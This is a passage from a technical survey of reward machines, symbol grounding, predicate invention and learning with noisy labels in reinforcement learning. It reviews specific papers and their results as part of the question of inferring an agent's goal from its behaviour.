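*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* drops the assumption that the machine is known. The program learns the entries of the matrices together with the grounder, using the same reward error. A temperature setting in the output function pushes each row toward a single 1 and the rest 0, so the result behaves increasingly like an ordinary automaton. In the gridworld tasks from 2024, agents that used this system generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially when the task included something to avoid. Allowing the machine 30 states instead of 5 made little difference.

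The program still received the true number of symbols, five, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic for many applications. That number would be hard to learn from the rewards. In the task of visiting three items, the gem and the empty cells have the same effect on the machine, so a system with four symbols would predict every reward as well as one with five. Someone choosing propositions based on these rewards would have no reason to include one for the gem.

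The paper reports training rewards but does not measure whether the grounder labels images correctly. Measuring this would first require matching the learned symbols to the real ones, because each solution with five symbols has 5! = 120 versions that differ only in how the symbols are named. The paper also describes the learned automata as more explainable than recurrent networks. That is true of their structure, but the symbols on the transitions have no meaning until someone looks at the images that trigger them.

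### Many tasks for one grounder

Different tasks have different shortcuts, so fewer wrong maps work for several tasks at once. Visiting the pickaxe, lava and door in any order allows 24 maps. Adding a second task, visiting the pickaxe and then the lava, fixes the names of both. Because the first task requires three different names, the door's name is then fixed as well, and only the 2² = 4 ways of naming the gem and the empty cells remain. Adding a third task, visiting the gem, leaves only the identity map.

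Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, apply this to 10,000 LTL formulas. They train one agent on all of them. Each formula has its own machine, and the machines share one grounder. After each image, the program uses the grounder's most likely symbol to rewrite the formula to contain only what the agent still has to do. "Visit the egg, then the pickaxe, then the door" becomes "visit the pickaxe, then the door" once the agent has reached the egg. The policy then acts on the image and the rewritten formula.

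The reward is sparse. It is 1 when the agent has satisfied the formula, −1 when it has made the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. To avoid filling the training data with uninformative episodes, the program keeps an episode whose rewards are all 0 only if the rewritten formula became true or false during it, because the grounder must then have made a mistake.

Pannacci and colleagues also make the grounding harder to learn by rearranging the items in every episode, so the grounder has to recognize a pickaxe wherever it is. They point out that the items in the 2024 gridworld were always in the same places, so a grounder needed to recognize only one image per symbol. The earlier success with images is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

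In the new gridworld, the grounder converged within a million frames, or 5% of a training run. It learned faster when the tasks included something to avoid, because a violation gives a negative reward immediately, whereas the other tasks give no signal until the agent completes the whole formula. The average return on training tasks without avoidance was 1.000, the same as with the true labelling function. The average return on unfamiliar tasks with longer sequences and an item to avoid was 0.767, compared with 0.745 with the true labels. An earlier method, which builds a separate network for each formula out of learned pieces, scored about zero on the avoidance tasks.

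Pannacci and colleagues measured the accuracy of the grounding as well as the reward. Their results in FlatWorld, where an agent moves continuously on a plane with colored circular zones, show that an agent can perform badly even with a good grounding. Every method failed to learn the avoidance tasks, including the one given the true labels, yet the grounder reached an accuracy above 95%. In the earlier gridworld, by contrast, an agent could perform well with two symbols swapped.

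The method learns the intended meaning of each symbol because a symbol such as `pickaxe` appears in thousands of formulas, and the environment calculates the reward for each formula from the true labels. In effect, the designers communicate the symbols' meanings through the rewards. By contrast, an observer watching an agent with a single fixed goal has only one task to learn from. The method also still assumes that exactly one symbol is true at a time.

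### Labels instead of rewards

A few labels can resolve the ambiguity that rewards leave. In the task with 24 maps, one labelled image of the pickaxe and one of the lava would fix the names of all three required items, and two more would fix those of the gem and the empty cells. These four labels would be enough, provided the grounder treats all images of an item alike.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues ground symbols using only labels. They train a network to predict the truth value of every proposition, using recorded trajectories in which every step is correctly labelled with these values. Each proposition has its own yes-or-no output, so several can be true at once. A person can then write any reward machine over these propositions, and the agent calculates its own rewards by running the machine on the predicted labels, so it needs no reward from the environment.

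Their harder test uses a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, built on the robotics benchmark Meta-World. The 11 propositions cover whether each drawer is open, whether the arm has lifted each box, and whether each box is in each drawer. The researchers steered the arm by hand to record 350 trajectories and labelled them with a handwritten function. They deliberately handled at most one box in each recording.

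Predicted labels alone were not enough, because an arm that moves at random almost never lifts a box and so almost never receives a reward. Li and colleagues also used the recordings to estimate how close the agent is to making each proposition and its negation true, which takes 22 estimates for 11 propositions. To judge progress toward a compound condition, the program takes the smaller of two estimates for "and" and the larger for "or". This rule is approximate. For "and", it overestimates progress when the two conditions conflict, such as when each is easy to reach but they can't hold together.

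With this guidance, the robot learned to pick up all three boxes in order in every test run, although no recording showed this. In 61% of tests, it found and lifted a green box hidden in a drawer. Without the guidance, it scored 0 on all three robot tasks. Using a network trained on the same recordings to predict whole-task rewards directly also led to a score of 0, because the agent found behavior to which the network wrongly assigned high rewards.

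This is good evidence that separately grounded propositions transfer to new goals. It is weaker evidence about images, since the robot's observations were lists of positions, and the test with images used a simple 8×8 grid and 5,000 random trajectories. Although 350 trajectories is a small number, each has 11 labels at every step, so the method reduces the need for demonstrations more than the need for labels.

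If `coin` and `right_end` are always true together, labels can't separate them either, because a network can learn to recognize the end of the corridor for both. Li and colleagues say the recordings should cover the environment's states well but needn't cover every way of moving through them. They also list ambiguity in the propositions as a remaining concern.

### Symbols from image segmentation

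All these methods start with a list of symbols, or at least the number of symbols. In *DeepSynth*, Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019) instead obtain the list from the images. They assume that an existing segmentation program, which divides an image into distinct objects without human labels, can supply candidate symbols. In the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, these include ladders, a rope, a key and a door. The names are arbitrary, so the symbols could also be called obj₁, obj₂ and so on.

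The player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, climb down another ladder and jump over a skull to reach the key and collect the first reward. Until then, a method that learns from rewards has nothing to learn from. DeepSynth instead records the sequence of objects that the agent encounters while exploring and builds the smallest automaton consistent with that record, trying one state first, then two, and so on. An automaton built only from observed sequences tends to allow too much, so DeepSynth also removes short sequences of transitions that never occurred in the record. It then uses the automaton to encourage the agent to explore objects in new orders. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that this reduced the number of training iterations by two orders of magnitude compared with existing approaches.

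Here, every object that the segmentation program identifies gets a symbol, whether or not it affects the reward, so the gem would have one. In CoinRun, the coin would probably get a symbol, and the wall at the end of the level might. There would be no symbol for "the agent has just moved right", which seemed necessary to describe the trained policy, because it is not an object in any single image.

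### The reward and the agent's goal

The training signal matters more than the network for inferring an agent's goal. A grounder trained on rewards learns to recognize whatever the rewards depend on. In CoinRun levels where the coin's position is random, it learns to recognize the coin, even if the trained agent pursues something else.

Using only the original levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, doesn't solve the problem. The symbol could come to represent either the coin or the end of the level, depending on which features the grounder learns. The grounder and the agent's policy are separate networks and may resolve this ambiguity differently, so if the grounder learns to detect the end of the level, that isn't evidence that the agent learned to seek it. Even in Umili and colleagues' design, where the policy receives the machine state, it also receives the image and may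 respond to features that the symbols leave out.

The test for unremovable shortcuts would not detect the mistake either. With the symbols `coin` and `empty` and the goal F coin, the only map that preserves the task is the identity, so the test finds no wrong renamings. It considers only ways of exchanging the listed symbols, but the mistake here is to ground `coin` in being at the right-hand end, a property that has no symbol.

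An observer could train the same architecture to predict the agent's actions, the kind of evidence Shehab and colleagues use, instead of the rewards. The symbols would then have to distinguish images on which the agent acts differently, but the recordings would still need to include some with the coin away from the right-hand end.

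## Proposing new predicates with search and pretrained models

A program can add symbols to the list instead of learning where the listed ones are true. Researchers call this predicate invention. Most methods repeatedly generate candidate predicates, work out where each one is true in the data, and keep those that improve a score. A predicate takes objects as arguments, so one new predicate adds many propositions. With five blocks on a table, On(x, y) gives 20 propositions, one for each ordered pair of different blocks.

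Most of this work comes from robot planning, where the robot knows its goal but lacks the predicates to plan for it. An observer has seen the behavior but doesn't know the goal. The same candidate predicates could serve both purposes, but the score used to choose among them is harder to reuse, because a predicate that helps a robot plan may have nothing to do with what an observed agent wants.

### Deriving symbols from skills

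Before generating candidate predicates, one can ask which symbols an agent needs. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) answers this for an agent that plans with a fixed set of skills, such as "open the cupboard". Each skill o can start in any state from a set I_o, and running it leaves the agent in a state from a second set. A symbol is a name for a set of states, with a test for whether a given state belongs to it.

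Suppose a robot is somewhere in the set Z and plans to run skill 1 and then skill 2. It can be certain of completing the plan exactly when

Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I₂

where Im(Z, o₁), the image, contains every state in which skill 1 might leave the robot if it starts in Z. A longer plan adds one condition per skill. Symbols for the starting sets and a way to compute images are therefore sufficient to check any plan. They are also necessary, because any other correct test has to check the same conditions.

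Many skills, such as "go to the cooler", end in much the same state wherever they start. For such skills, one symbol for the precondition and one for the effect are enough, even when the images are arbitrarily complicated. Skills that change only part of the world, such as the position of one object, need some extra symbols for the parts they leave alone.

Konidaris and colleagues had a robot learn symbols from its sensor data for a task domain in which it moved a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. They interpret these symbols as "at the cooler", "the cupboard is open" and so on. A standard planner used the symbols to solve two tasks in about five milliseconds each. The robot learned no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". The bottle could be in only three places, so if it was in neither the cooler nor the gripper, it had to be in the cupboard. The goal of putting the bottle in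 the cupboard therefore became a combination of conditions that included "the gripper is empty" and "the bottle is not in the cooler". This works for planning, but it could mislead an observer who inferred a goal in this vocabulary, because both conditions would also be true if someone left the bottle on the floor.

The symbols an agent needs also depend on its skills. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot in a room with two alternative sets of navigation skills. If its skills take it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If it follows walls until it reaches a corner or a door, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". In the five-cell corridor, an agent whose only skills are walking to the left wall and walking to the right wall would need a symbol for `right_end` but none for `coin`.

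This dependence is somewhat appealing for goal inference because it ties the vocabulary to what the agent can do rather than to what an observer notices. If every skill ends in a fixed set of states, the agent can plan only for goals that include one of those sets in full, which narrows the candidate goals. But the observer has to know the skills, and a trained network doesn't list them. The proof also takes the goal as given. Konidaris and colleagues treat it as one more skill, which can start only in the goal states, so someone must already have specified those states.

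### Searching a grammar of predicates

In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) search for predicates without first working out which ones are necessary. Bilevel planning first looks for a rough plan in terms of predicates, such as "pick up block 2, then stack it on block 3", then looks for exact grasps and positions that carry it out. If it finds no grasps and positions that work, it tries another rough plan.

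The program receives 50 to 200 demonstrations, the features of each object, such as position and size, and the predicates needed to state the goals. For block stacking, these are On and OnTable. It builds further candidates from a small grammar:

- A basic candidate compares one feature of one object with a threshold, as in "the block's size is at most 0.5". Features are on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold 0.5 costs nothing, 0.25 and 0.75 cost 1, odd multiples of an eighth cost 2, and so on.
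- Negating a candidate adds 1 to its cost.
- Putting "for all" in front of a candidate also adds 1. For example, "for all x, x is not on y" means that nothing is on y.

The program lists 200 candidate predicates in order of cost. It drops any candidate that has the same truth values as an earlier one throughout the data, as the formula search of Bathie and colleagues does.

In the corridor, `right_end` has a cost of 2, because it is the negation of "the agent's cell is at most 0.75" on the rescaled axis. `coin` again requires comparing two features, which this grammar cannot express. The program would have `coin` only if someone supplied it as a goal predicate. Silver and colleagues included an environment with the same difficulty, where a screwdriver works only if its shape is close enough to the screw's.

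### Scoring predicates by planning time

To score a set of predicates, the program first learns a rule for each skill from the demonstrations. It groups the steps in which the same skill changed the same predicates. Predicates that were true before every step in a group become preconditions. If the robot once picked up a purple object and once a red one, the preconditions don't include color.

A planner then uses these rules to find rough plans. Checking whether each plan can be carried out would take too long, so the program compares its length with that of the demonstration:

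probability that the plan works ≈ (1 − ε) · ε^|plan length − demonstration length|, with ε = 10⁻⁵

One program starts with the goal predicates and repeatedly adds the candidate that most reduces its estimate of total planning time, until no candidate reduces it. It bases the estimate on the amount of searching and the probability that each plan will work. Because the demonstrations are close to optimal, a much shorter plan has probably overlooked an obstacle, so it gets a low probability. Chou and colleagues reject formulas for a similar reason.

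In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the goal is to have block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3, but block 4 is on top of block 2. If nothing else is in the way, the real solution takes six steps. The formula then gives these probabilities for the plan at each stage:

| Predicates | Plan | Steps | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, OnTable | Stack 2 on 3, stack 1 on 2 | 2 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
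| Holding added | Pick up 2, stack it, pick up 1, stack it | 4 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| NothingAbove added | Pick up 4, then the same four steps | 5 | about 10⁻⁵ |
| HandEmpty added | Pick up 4, put it on the table, then the same four steps | 6 | 0.99999 |

With only the goal predicates, the planner produces plans in which the robot stacks blocks it hasn't picked up. Each new predicate rules out one kind of impossible plan. The researchers named the new predicates themselves, since the program produces only feature tests.

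Silver and colleagues compared several ways of choosing predicates in four simulated environments. The table gives the percentage of 50 new tasks that the robot solved within ten seconds of planning, averaged over ten runs:

| Environment | Goal predicates only | Hand-written | Chosen by planning time | Chosen by prediction error | Chosen by fit to demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks on a line | 39.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
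| Stacking blocks | 3.2 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 19.0 | 64.8 |
| Painting and storing widgets | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 |
| Using tools | 0.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 26.2 | 64.2 |

Predicates chosen to reduce planning time did about as well as hand-written ones, even in the tools environment, where the grammar can't express everything that matters. However, the demonstrations came from a planner that used the hand-written predicates, so those predicates had already shaped the training data. The search also slowed learning, which took nearly three hours for block stacking, compared with under two minutes when a person supplied the predicates.

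Choosing predicates by prediction error failed because the search stopped too early. In block stacking, Holding and the goal predicates were enough to predict every recorded change, so the method stopped without adding HandEmpty. A vocabulary large enough for predicting what happens next can therefore be much too small for deciding what to do.

Some of the invented predicates mainly helped the planner. In the first environment, the program added "this block is not on any target", which stops the planner from considering moves of blocks already in place. Planning was about seven times faster than with the hand-written set. In block stacking, Silver and colleagues replaced the planner's heuristic, its rule for estimating how much work remains, with one that often gives wrong estimates. The search then created an average of 3,883 nodes with hand-written predicates and 122 with invented ones.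 The researchers traced the improvement to predicates that offset the new heuristic's errors. The choice of vocabulary therefore depends partly on the planner's weaknesses, which are unrelated to the goal.

### Letting pretrained models propose and judge

A grammar over given features can't express what the features leave out. Recent methods therefore use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. The model can propose predicates in words or code and judge from images where they are true.

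*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) represents each predicate as a short Python program. The program for Holding first checks the robot's gripper and returns false if the fingers are open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the robot and the block and asks the model whether the robot is holding the block. Other predicates build on existing ones. OnPlate is true of a block if it rests on a plate or on another block for which OnPlate is true.

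The robot has no demonstrations and learns by trying to solve training tasks. Liang and colleagues prompt the model for candidates in three ways:

- They show it states in which a skill succeeded and states in which it failed, and ask for code that tells the two apart.
- They show it images from before or after a successful skill, and ask for code that describes what changed.
- They ask it for logical extensions of the predicates it already has, without showing any data.

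Many of the resulting candidates are useless, so Liang and colleagues' program scores sets of predicates to decide which to keep. At first, it favors simple sets that help it predict when a skill will succeed or fail, because the robot may not yet have a successful plan to learn from. Once the robot has solved enough tasks, the program scores the sets by planning time instead.

The robot trained on 5 to 20 tasks in each of five simulated environments and then faced 50 harder ones. It solved nearly all of them, about as many as a robot with hand-designed predicates and rules. A version that could use only object features had trouble telling whether a jug was inside a coffee machine or whether a block was too heavy to lift. This is good evidence that open-ended questions about images capture information that predicates built from object features miss, but weaker evidence that the answers are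 correct, because the solve rate tests them only indirectly. Liang and colleagues write that no vision-language model is fully accurate, even when asked whether a robot is holding a jug. To reduce errors, they number the objects in the image and show the model the previous image, the previous action and its own previous answer.

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an observer's situation, because its program learns from fewer than 15 recordings of a person doing a task. A vision-language model receives all the images from one recording, along with the names of the actions and objects, and proposes statements such as "the apple is on the coffee table". The program turns each statement into a predicate by replacing the objects with variables. The same model then labels every predicate in every image as true, false or unknown, and the program counts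 "unknown" as false. Where object features are available, the program also adds candidate predicates from Silver and colleagues' grammar.

No person checks the labels. The program relies on selecting predicates by planning time to remove those that are redundant or that the model labels unreliably. It also relaxes the rule for preconditions, because a single wrong "false" label would otherwise delete a genuine precondition.

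In one test on a real robot, six recordings showed a person wiping a table and throwing things away. The goal predicates included WipedOffTable and InsideContainer, and the program added others such as NoObjectsOnTop. In a different room, the robot then had to get an eraser out of a bin, clear an obstacle, wipe the table and put the eraser back. No recording contained this sequence. In three simulated environments, the method solved more new tasks than the alternatives Athalye and colleagues tested. The invented predicates worked in new situations, but the researchers could state new goals only in the initial predicates.

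Other work gives the pretrained model still more information about the goal. *ExoPredicator* (2025) prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the robot's goal and the existing predicates to propose a small set of essential new ones. It favors sets that lead the planner quickly to plans resembling successful demonstrations. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses a pretrained model to write the whole reward machine from an image and a plain-language description of the task. This makes it easier for a person to give an agent a goal, but an observer trying to infer an agent's goal would need to supply the task description, which is what goal inference is supposed to find.

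Another approach uses no list of candidates. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) argues that lists written by programs or pretrained models limit the methods that use them in complicated environments, and trains neural networks to serve as predicates instead. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses pretrained models for the same task and still describes discovering a rich set of predicates as particularly challenging. A neural predicate can detect a property that has no name, but someone then has to inspect the images to find out what it detects, as with the symbols in a fully learned reward machine.

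### Choosing predicates for an unknown goal

For an observer, the main benefit of a pretrained model is a wider range of candidate predicates. A hand-written list is limited to what one person thought of, and the grammar is limited to simple tests on features that someone chose to measure. A pretrained model can propose anything it can describe in words and label anything it can recognize in an image. Given recordings of CoinRun, it would probably suggest "the character is touching the coin" and "the character is at the end of the level". It might also suggest "the character has just moved right", which DeepSynth could not supply. It could label this predicate if it were also given the previous image and action, as in Athalye and colleagues' design.

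Training on human language also biases the model toward ordinary concepts. It is much more likely to propose `coin` than `coight`, the corridor version of "grue". This bias resembles Goodman's preference for established predicates, though a trained agent may still use other categories.

The proposals still depend on what information the observer gives the model. Athalye and colleagues' program deletes any statement that mentions an object outside the given list. If the list contained only the agent and the coin, the program would delete "the agent is touching the end wall" but keep "the agent is at the right-hand end".

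Selection is harder to transfer. Suppose the program receives `right_end` as the corridor agent's goal. Predicates about the agent's position help the program plan because they determine how far the agent still has to walk. The coin neither blocks nor enables a step, so adding `coin` would not make planning faster, and the program would leave it out. If the program instead receives `coin` as the goal, `coin` is in the vocabulary from the start. In both cases, the agent's behavior has no influence on whether `coin` is included.

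Selecting predicates by planning time can miss ones needed to describe an agent's preferences. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and an observer needs predicates for color to describe that preference. But color did not affect which moves were possible, so selection by planning time would probably not have kept those predicates.

Planning success is relevant to an observer because an agent pursuing a goal has to bring about the preconditions of its later actions. If a robot clears a table before wiping it, NoObjectsOnTop helps explain why it cleared the table. But the predicate describes a means, and the end may be a state that makes no further action possible or easier. A vocabulary selected for planning is therefore likely to describe the steps toward a goal better than the goal itself.

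One alternative is to score predicates by how well they explain the agent's choices. The last column of Silver and colleagues' table shows results for a method that does this. It assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, takes the better action, and chooses the predicates that make the demonstrations most probable. The robot solved fewer tasks with these predicates in three of the four environments. This suggests they are less useful for planning, but the experiment did not test whether they explained the demonstrator's choices better. The method also received the goal of every demonstration. An observer without the goals would have to compare combinations of predicates and goals.

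### How many goals a broad pool covers

The selection problem may matter little in practice. An observer could skip the planning score, ask a pretrained model for fifty or a hundred candidates, and give all of them to a formula search. The earlier counts suggest that a larger vocabulary is practical as long as formulas stay short and the observer can get enough informative examples. Nearly every proposition in the experiments so far has an ordinary name, so a pretrained model could easily have listed `roomClean`, `pickaxe`, `hot` or "the fork is in its place".

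This argument is convincing when people set the task. People tell a household robot what to do in words, and a person could usually see whether it has succeeded. If the robot does what its owner asked, a broad pool will probably contain the propositions its goal requires. The main risk is then that the model mislabels some of them.

The argument also applies to some extent to goals that nobody intended. "At the end of the level" and "yellow" are ordinary descriptions, even though the designers of those experiments had trained the agents for something else. The observer in CoinRun who considered only `coin` could have described the other goal but hadn't thought of it, and a model asked for fifty candidates would probably have included it.

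Proposing predicates with search and pretrained models works least well for properties that have no short description or that the images don't show. A trained network might respond to a particular texture, or to a combination of shapes that no one has named. Search can find a formula for some of these combinations, but only if their parts are in the pool of candidate predicates and the formula is short enough. Neural predicates could represent the rest, but learning them for an unknown goal would require a training signal from the agent's own choices.

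## What happens when the labels are wrong

A program may have the right propositions, but its labeling function L may still assign some wrong labels. With temporal operators, one wrong label can make the verdict on a whole trace wrong.

How often this happens depends on whether errors occur independently at each step or always in the same cells. Suppose an agent wanders in cells 1 to 4 of the corridor for 100 steps, while a program wrongly adds `coin` to an average of 1% of the labels. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the probability of at least one false `coin`, which makes F coin true, is 63%. If instead each cell has a 1% chance of being one that the program always mislabels, the probability is only about 4%, because there are only four cells to get wrong. A method that assumes one kind of error can be very inaccurate when the errors are of the other kind.

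### Tracking the machine state with unreliable labels

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies agents that know their reward machine but can't see the true labels. In its running example, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells of the robot's grid contain gold, and two contain iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like gold. The robot knows its position but can only estimate the probability that each cell contains gold. Its estimates for the two pyrite cells are 0.6 and 0.3.

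The simplest way to track the machine state is to round each probability to yes or no and trust the result. One dig in the 0.6 cell then moves the machine to the state for having gold, and the robot carries pyrite to the depot.

A more careful program keeps a probability for each machine state, as Umili and colleagues' neural reward machines do. Li and colleagues call this independent belief updating, because it treats the error in each label as independent of the others. If the robot digs three times in the 0.6 cell, the probability that it has gold rises from 0.6 to 0.84 and then to

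1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, and digging again brings no new evidence. The probability should stay at 0.6.

To avoid this, a program can predict the machine state from the whole history. In the mining example, Li and colleagues have the program ignore repeated digs in the same cell. In larger environments, they train a recurrent neural network on recorded histories that include the true machine state at each step.

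A method is consistent if, with some ideal labeller, it outputs the exact probability of each machine state given everything the agent has observed. In a fully observed environment, all three methods are consistent, because what the agent sees determines the true labels, so an ideal labeller makes no mistakes. In a partially observed environment, only the method that predicts from the history is guaranteed to be consistent.

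Like the paper's counterexamples, a closed box shows why trusting each label or updating independently can give the wrong probability. The box has a 0.5 probability of containing a coin. If it does, `coin` is true at every step, and the machine moves permanently from v₀ to v₁. Until someone opens the box, the correct probability of v₁ is 0.5, but a program that trusts each label can only output 0 or 1. Independent updating can output 0.5. If the box is then opened and found empty, the correct probability falls to 0, but independent updating can't lower its estimate to 0 because the machine has no transition out of v₁.

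The result for fully observed environments is not very reassuring. The mining robot's environment is fully observed, but both simpler methods still fail there because its labeller is not ideal.

### What the agents did

Li and colleagues tested the three methods in the mining grid and three other simulated environments. All agents received the true rewards during training.

| Environment | Trusting each label | Independent updating | Prediction from history |
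|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Usually dug in the 0.6 cell, then went to the depot | Dug repeatedly in the same cells | Dug in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reversed through the intersection, even on red | Waited for green | Waited for green |
| Kitchen | Went in and did the chores | Stayed outside | Went in and did the chores |
| Color matching | Learned the task | Learned the task | Learned the task |

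In the traffic environment, an agent drives to a package and back, and receives a penalty at the end if it has run a red light. Its only camera faces forward, so it can't see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so a program that rounds the probability of red to 0 or 1 records no violation when the agent reverses through the light.

The kitchen agent must make sure that three chores are done, and each is already done at the start with probability 1/3. Independent updating counts every step outside the kitchen as a new 1/3 chance that each chore is done. After ten steps, it gives a 95% probability that all three are done, but the correct figure is 1 in 27, or about 4%. Rounding worked better here, partly by luck, because it turned 1/3 into "not done", which was often false but sent the agent into the kitchen to check.

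In the color-matching task, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named color. The labels are least certain when the car's distance from a pillar is near the threshold for touching, and the trained agents could resolve this uncertainty by driving closer. On recordings of random driving, the machine state could be tracked accurately only by predicting it from the history. Someone watching recordings of an agent also can't make it drive closer to resolve an uncertain label.

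Agents that predicted from the history learned about as fast and as well as agents with the true labels in all four environments. Agents with a general-purpose memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. In the 2024 traffic environment, the vision-language model GPT-4o labelled nearly as well as a network trained for the purpose. A 2022 workshop paper had compared similar strategies using a different learning algorithm.

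The best method also needs the most information. Outside the mining grid, Li and colleagues trained the networks on 2,000 episodes per environment with correct labels and machine states. They list this as a limitation because each network works for only one machine and the training data may contain too few examples of rare transitions. This training also requires knowing the machine, which is what an observer doing goal inference is trying to find.

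### Revising the labels while learning the machine

Wrong labels can mean that no reward machine fits the rewards. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must take coffee to an office while avoiding obstacles. Because its sensors are faulty, it labels two neighboring cells `office`, when only the lower one is the office. Suppose the robot is in the upper cell with the coffee. It receives a reward if it moves down but not if it waits for a step, and the next label is `office` either way. The two trajectories have the same label trace but different rewards, so no machine fits both, just as when a proposition is missing.

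Their program therefore revises the labels as it goes. It keeps a probability for every proposition in every cell, updates it with each sensor reading, and treats the proposition as true if the probability is at least 0.5. Suppose a sensor is right 80% of the time, with fresh errors at each reading, and the program starts with even odds. Three readings of `office` in the same cell raise the probability to

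0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.985

In this case, repeated readings do provide new evidence. The probability is about the cell, so further readings improve the label without giving the machine extra chances to change state.

Verginis and colleagues' program also looks for a reward machine that fits the rewards under the current labels. When the labels change, the machine it learned from older traces may be wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, explain that the program therefore keeps two estimates of the labelling function. It uses one to produce learning examples, and the other is its best estimate so far. When the two differ too much, the program starts learning the machine again.

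Verginis and colleagues prove that the program eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one if each episode is long enough to explore the environment and if, from some point on, the program gives the correct labels a probability above 0.5. In their experiments, it converged better than a version that never updated its label probabilities. The program is hard to apply when states are continuous because it must track repeated visits to the same state.

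### Weighing traces instead of correcting labels

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), Parać, Nodari and colleagues leave the labels as they are and learn a reward machine that need not fit every trace. Their method, Prob-IRM, assumes each sensor's error rates are known and uses Bayes' rule to convert a reading into the probability that the proposition is true.

The probability that a reported label is correct can be low for rare events, even when the sensor is accurate. In one example, coffee is available in 2 of 108 cells, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent is in one of those 2 cells is 0.65, because false alarms can occur in any of the other 106.

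The program then learns a machine in three steps:

1. It samples several definite traces from each uncertain one. An event with probability 0.65 appears in about 65% of the samples.
2. It merges identical samples into one example and gives the example a penalty that grows with the number of copies. It also adjusts the penalties so that successes, failures and unfinished episodes all carry enough weight.
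3. It passes the examples to ILASP, a system for inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that account for examples. ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest total of rule length and penalties for unexplained examples.

Ignoring a trace produced by a rare sensor error incurs a smaller penalty than adding a transition to explain it. The program has error-free information about whether each episode succeeded, and it learns a new machine when the current one predicts these outcomes too poorly.

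A real event can be as rare as a labelling error, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Parac and colleagues describe a task in which reaching either A or B counts as success. Their program minimizes a total to which each transition adds 6 and ignoring all the examples would add 10. If half the examples end at A and half at B, ignoring the B examples adds 5, less than the transition needed to accept them, so the program returns a machine that accepts only A. They show that the program could alternate forever between accepting only A and accepting only B, even with perfect labels. In practice this is unlikely, because each switch requires far more new traces than the last.

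### Where the method breaks down

Both papers measure noise by the probability that a reported event really happened. This is easily mistaken for the sensor's accuracy, which can be much higher. With coffee in 2 of 108 cells, a value of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right at about 99.5% of steps. The method therefore handled coffee reports that were false about one time in five, but few wrong readings overall.

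| Task | Probability that a report is correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Parać and colleagues (2024)* | | |
| Coffee, then office | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | Close to a handwritten machine |
| Coffee and mail, then office | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | Close, except at 0.5 |
| Four locations in order | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | Fell short at 0.8 and 0.5 |
| Coffee, then office, with all relevant sensors noisy | 0.9 to 0.5 | Reliable down to about 0.75; did not finish in 24 hours at 0.5 |
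| *Parac and colleagues (2026)* | | |
| The two coffee tasks | 0.9, 0.8 | Close to a handwritten machine |
| Four locations in order | 0.9, 0.8 | Solved at 0.9, worse at 0.8 |
| Touching moving colored balls, three tasks | 0.9, 0.8 | Solved |
| Locations in order, longer sequences | 0.8 | Good up to three, worse at four, very poor at five |

Only the sensors for the first events in the task were noisy, except where the table mentions all sensors or longer sequences. The 2026 version uses a neural network instead of a table of values, so it can handle continuous states such as the positions of the balls. An earlier learner that treats every label as correct did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with noise.

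The collapse on long sequences occurs because a sampled trace is less likely to contain every event when the task has more of them. If each event has probability 0.8, a trace contains all three events of a short task with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, but all five events of a longer one with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. False reports further reduce the share of correct traces. ILASP also becomes slow. On the task with four locations, it took about 27% of the running time on average at 0.8, and up to 75% in the worst case.

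The table reports the reward that agents earned, not how often the program recovered the true machine. In one experiment in the 2026 paper, with all the relevant sensors noisy, agents did better with a learned machine that misdescribed the task than with the correct handwritten one. In the handwritten machine, small chances of a false coffee report and a false office report added up until the program ended the episode too early. The learned machine let this probability build up more slowly.

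Prob-IRM also uses the independent update that Li and colleagues criticize. In the 99% example, if the agent stays at the supposed coffee machine and the sensor reports coffee three times, the probability rises from 0.65 to 0.96. This is too high if the sensor always makes the same mistake in that cell, where the probability should stay at 0.65, and too low if its errors are independent, where it should exceed 0.9999. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report little practical effect in their experiments.

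### Errors that more data won't remove

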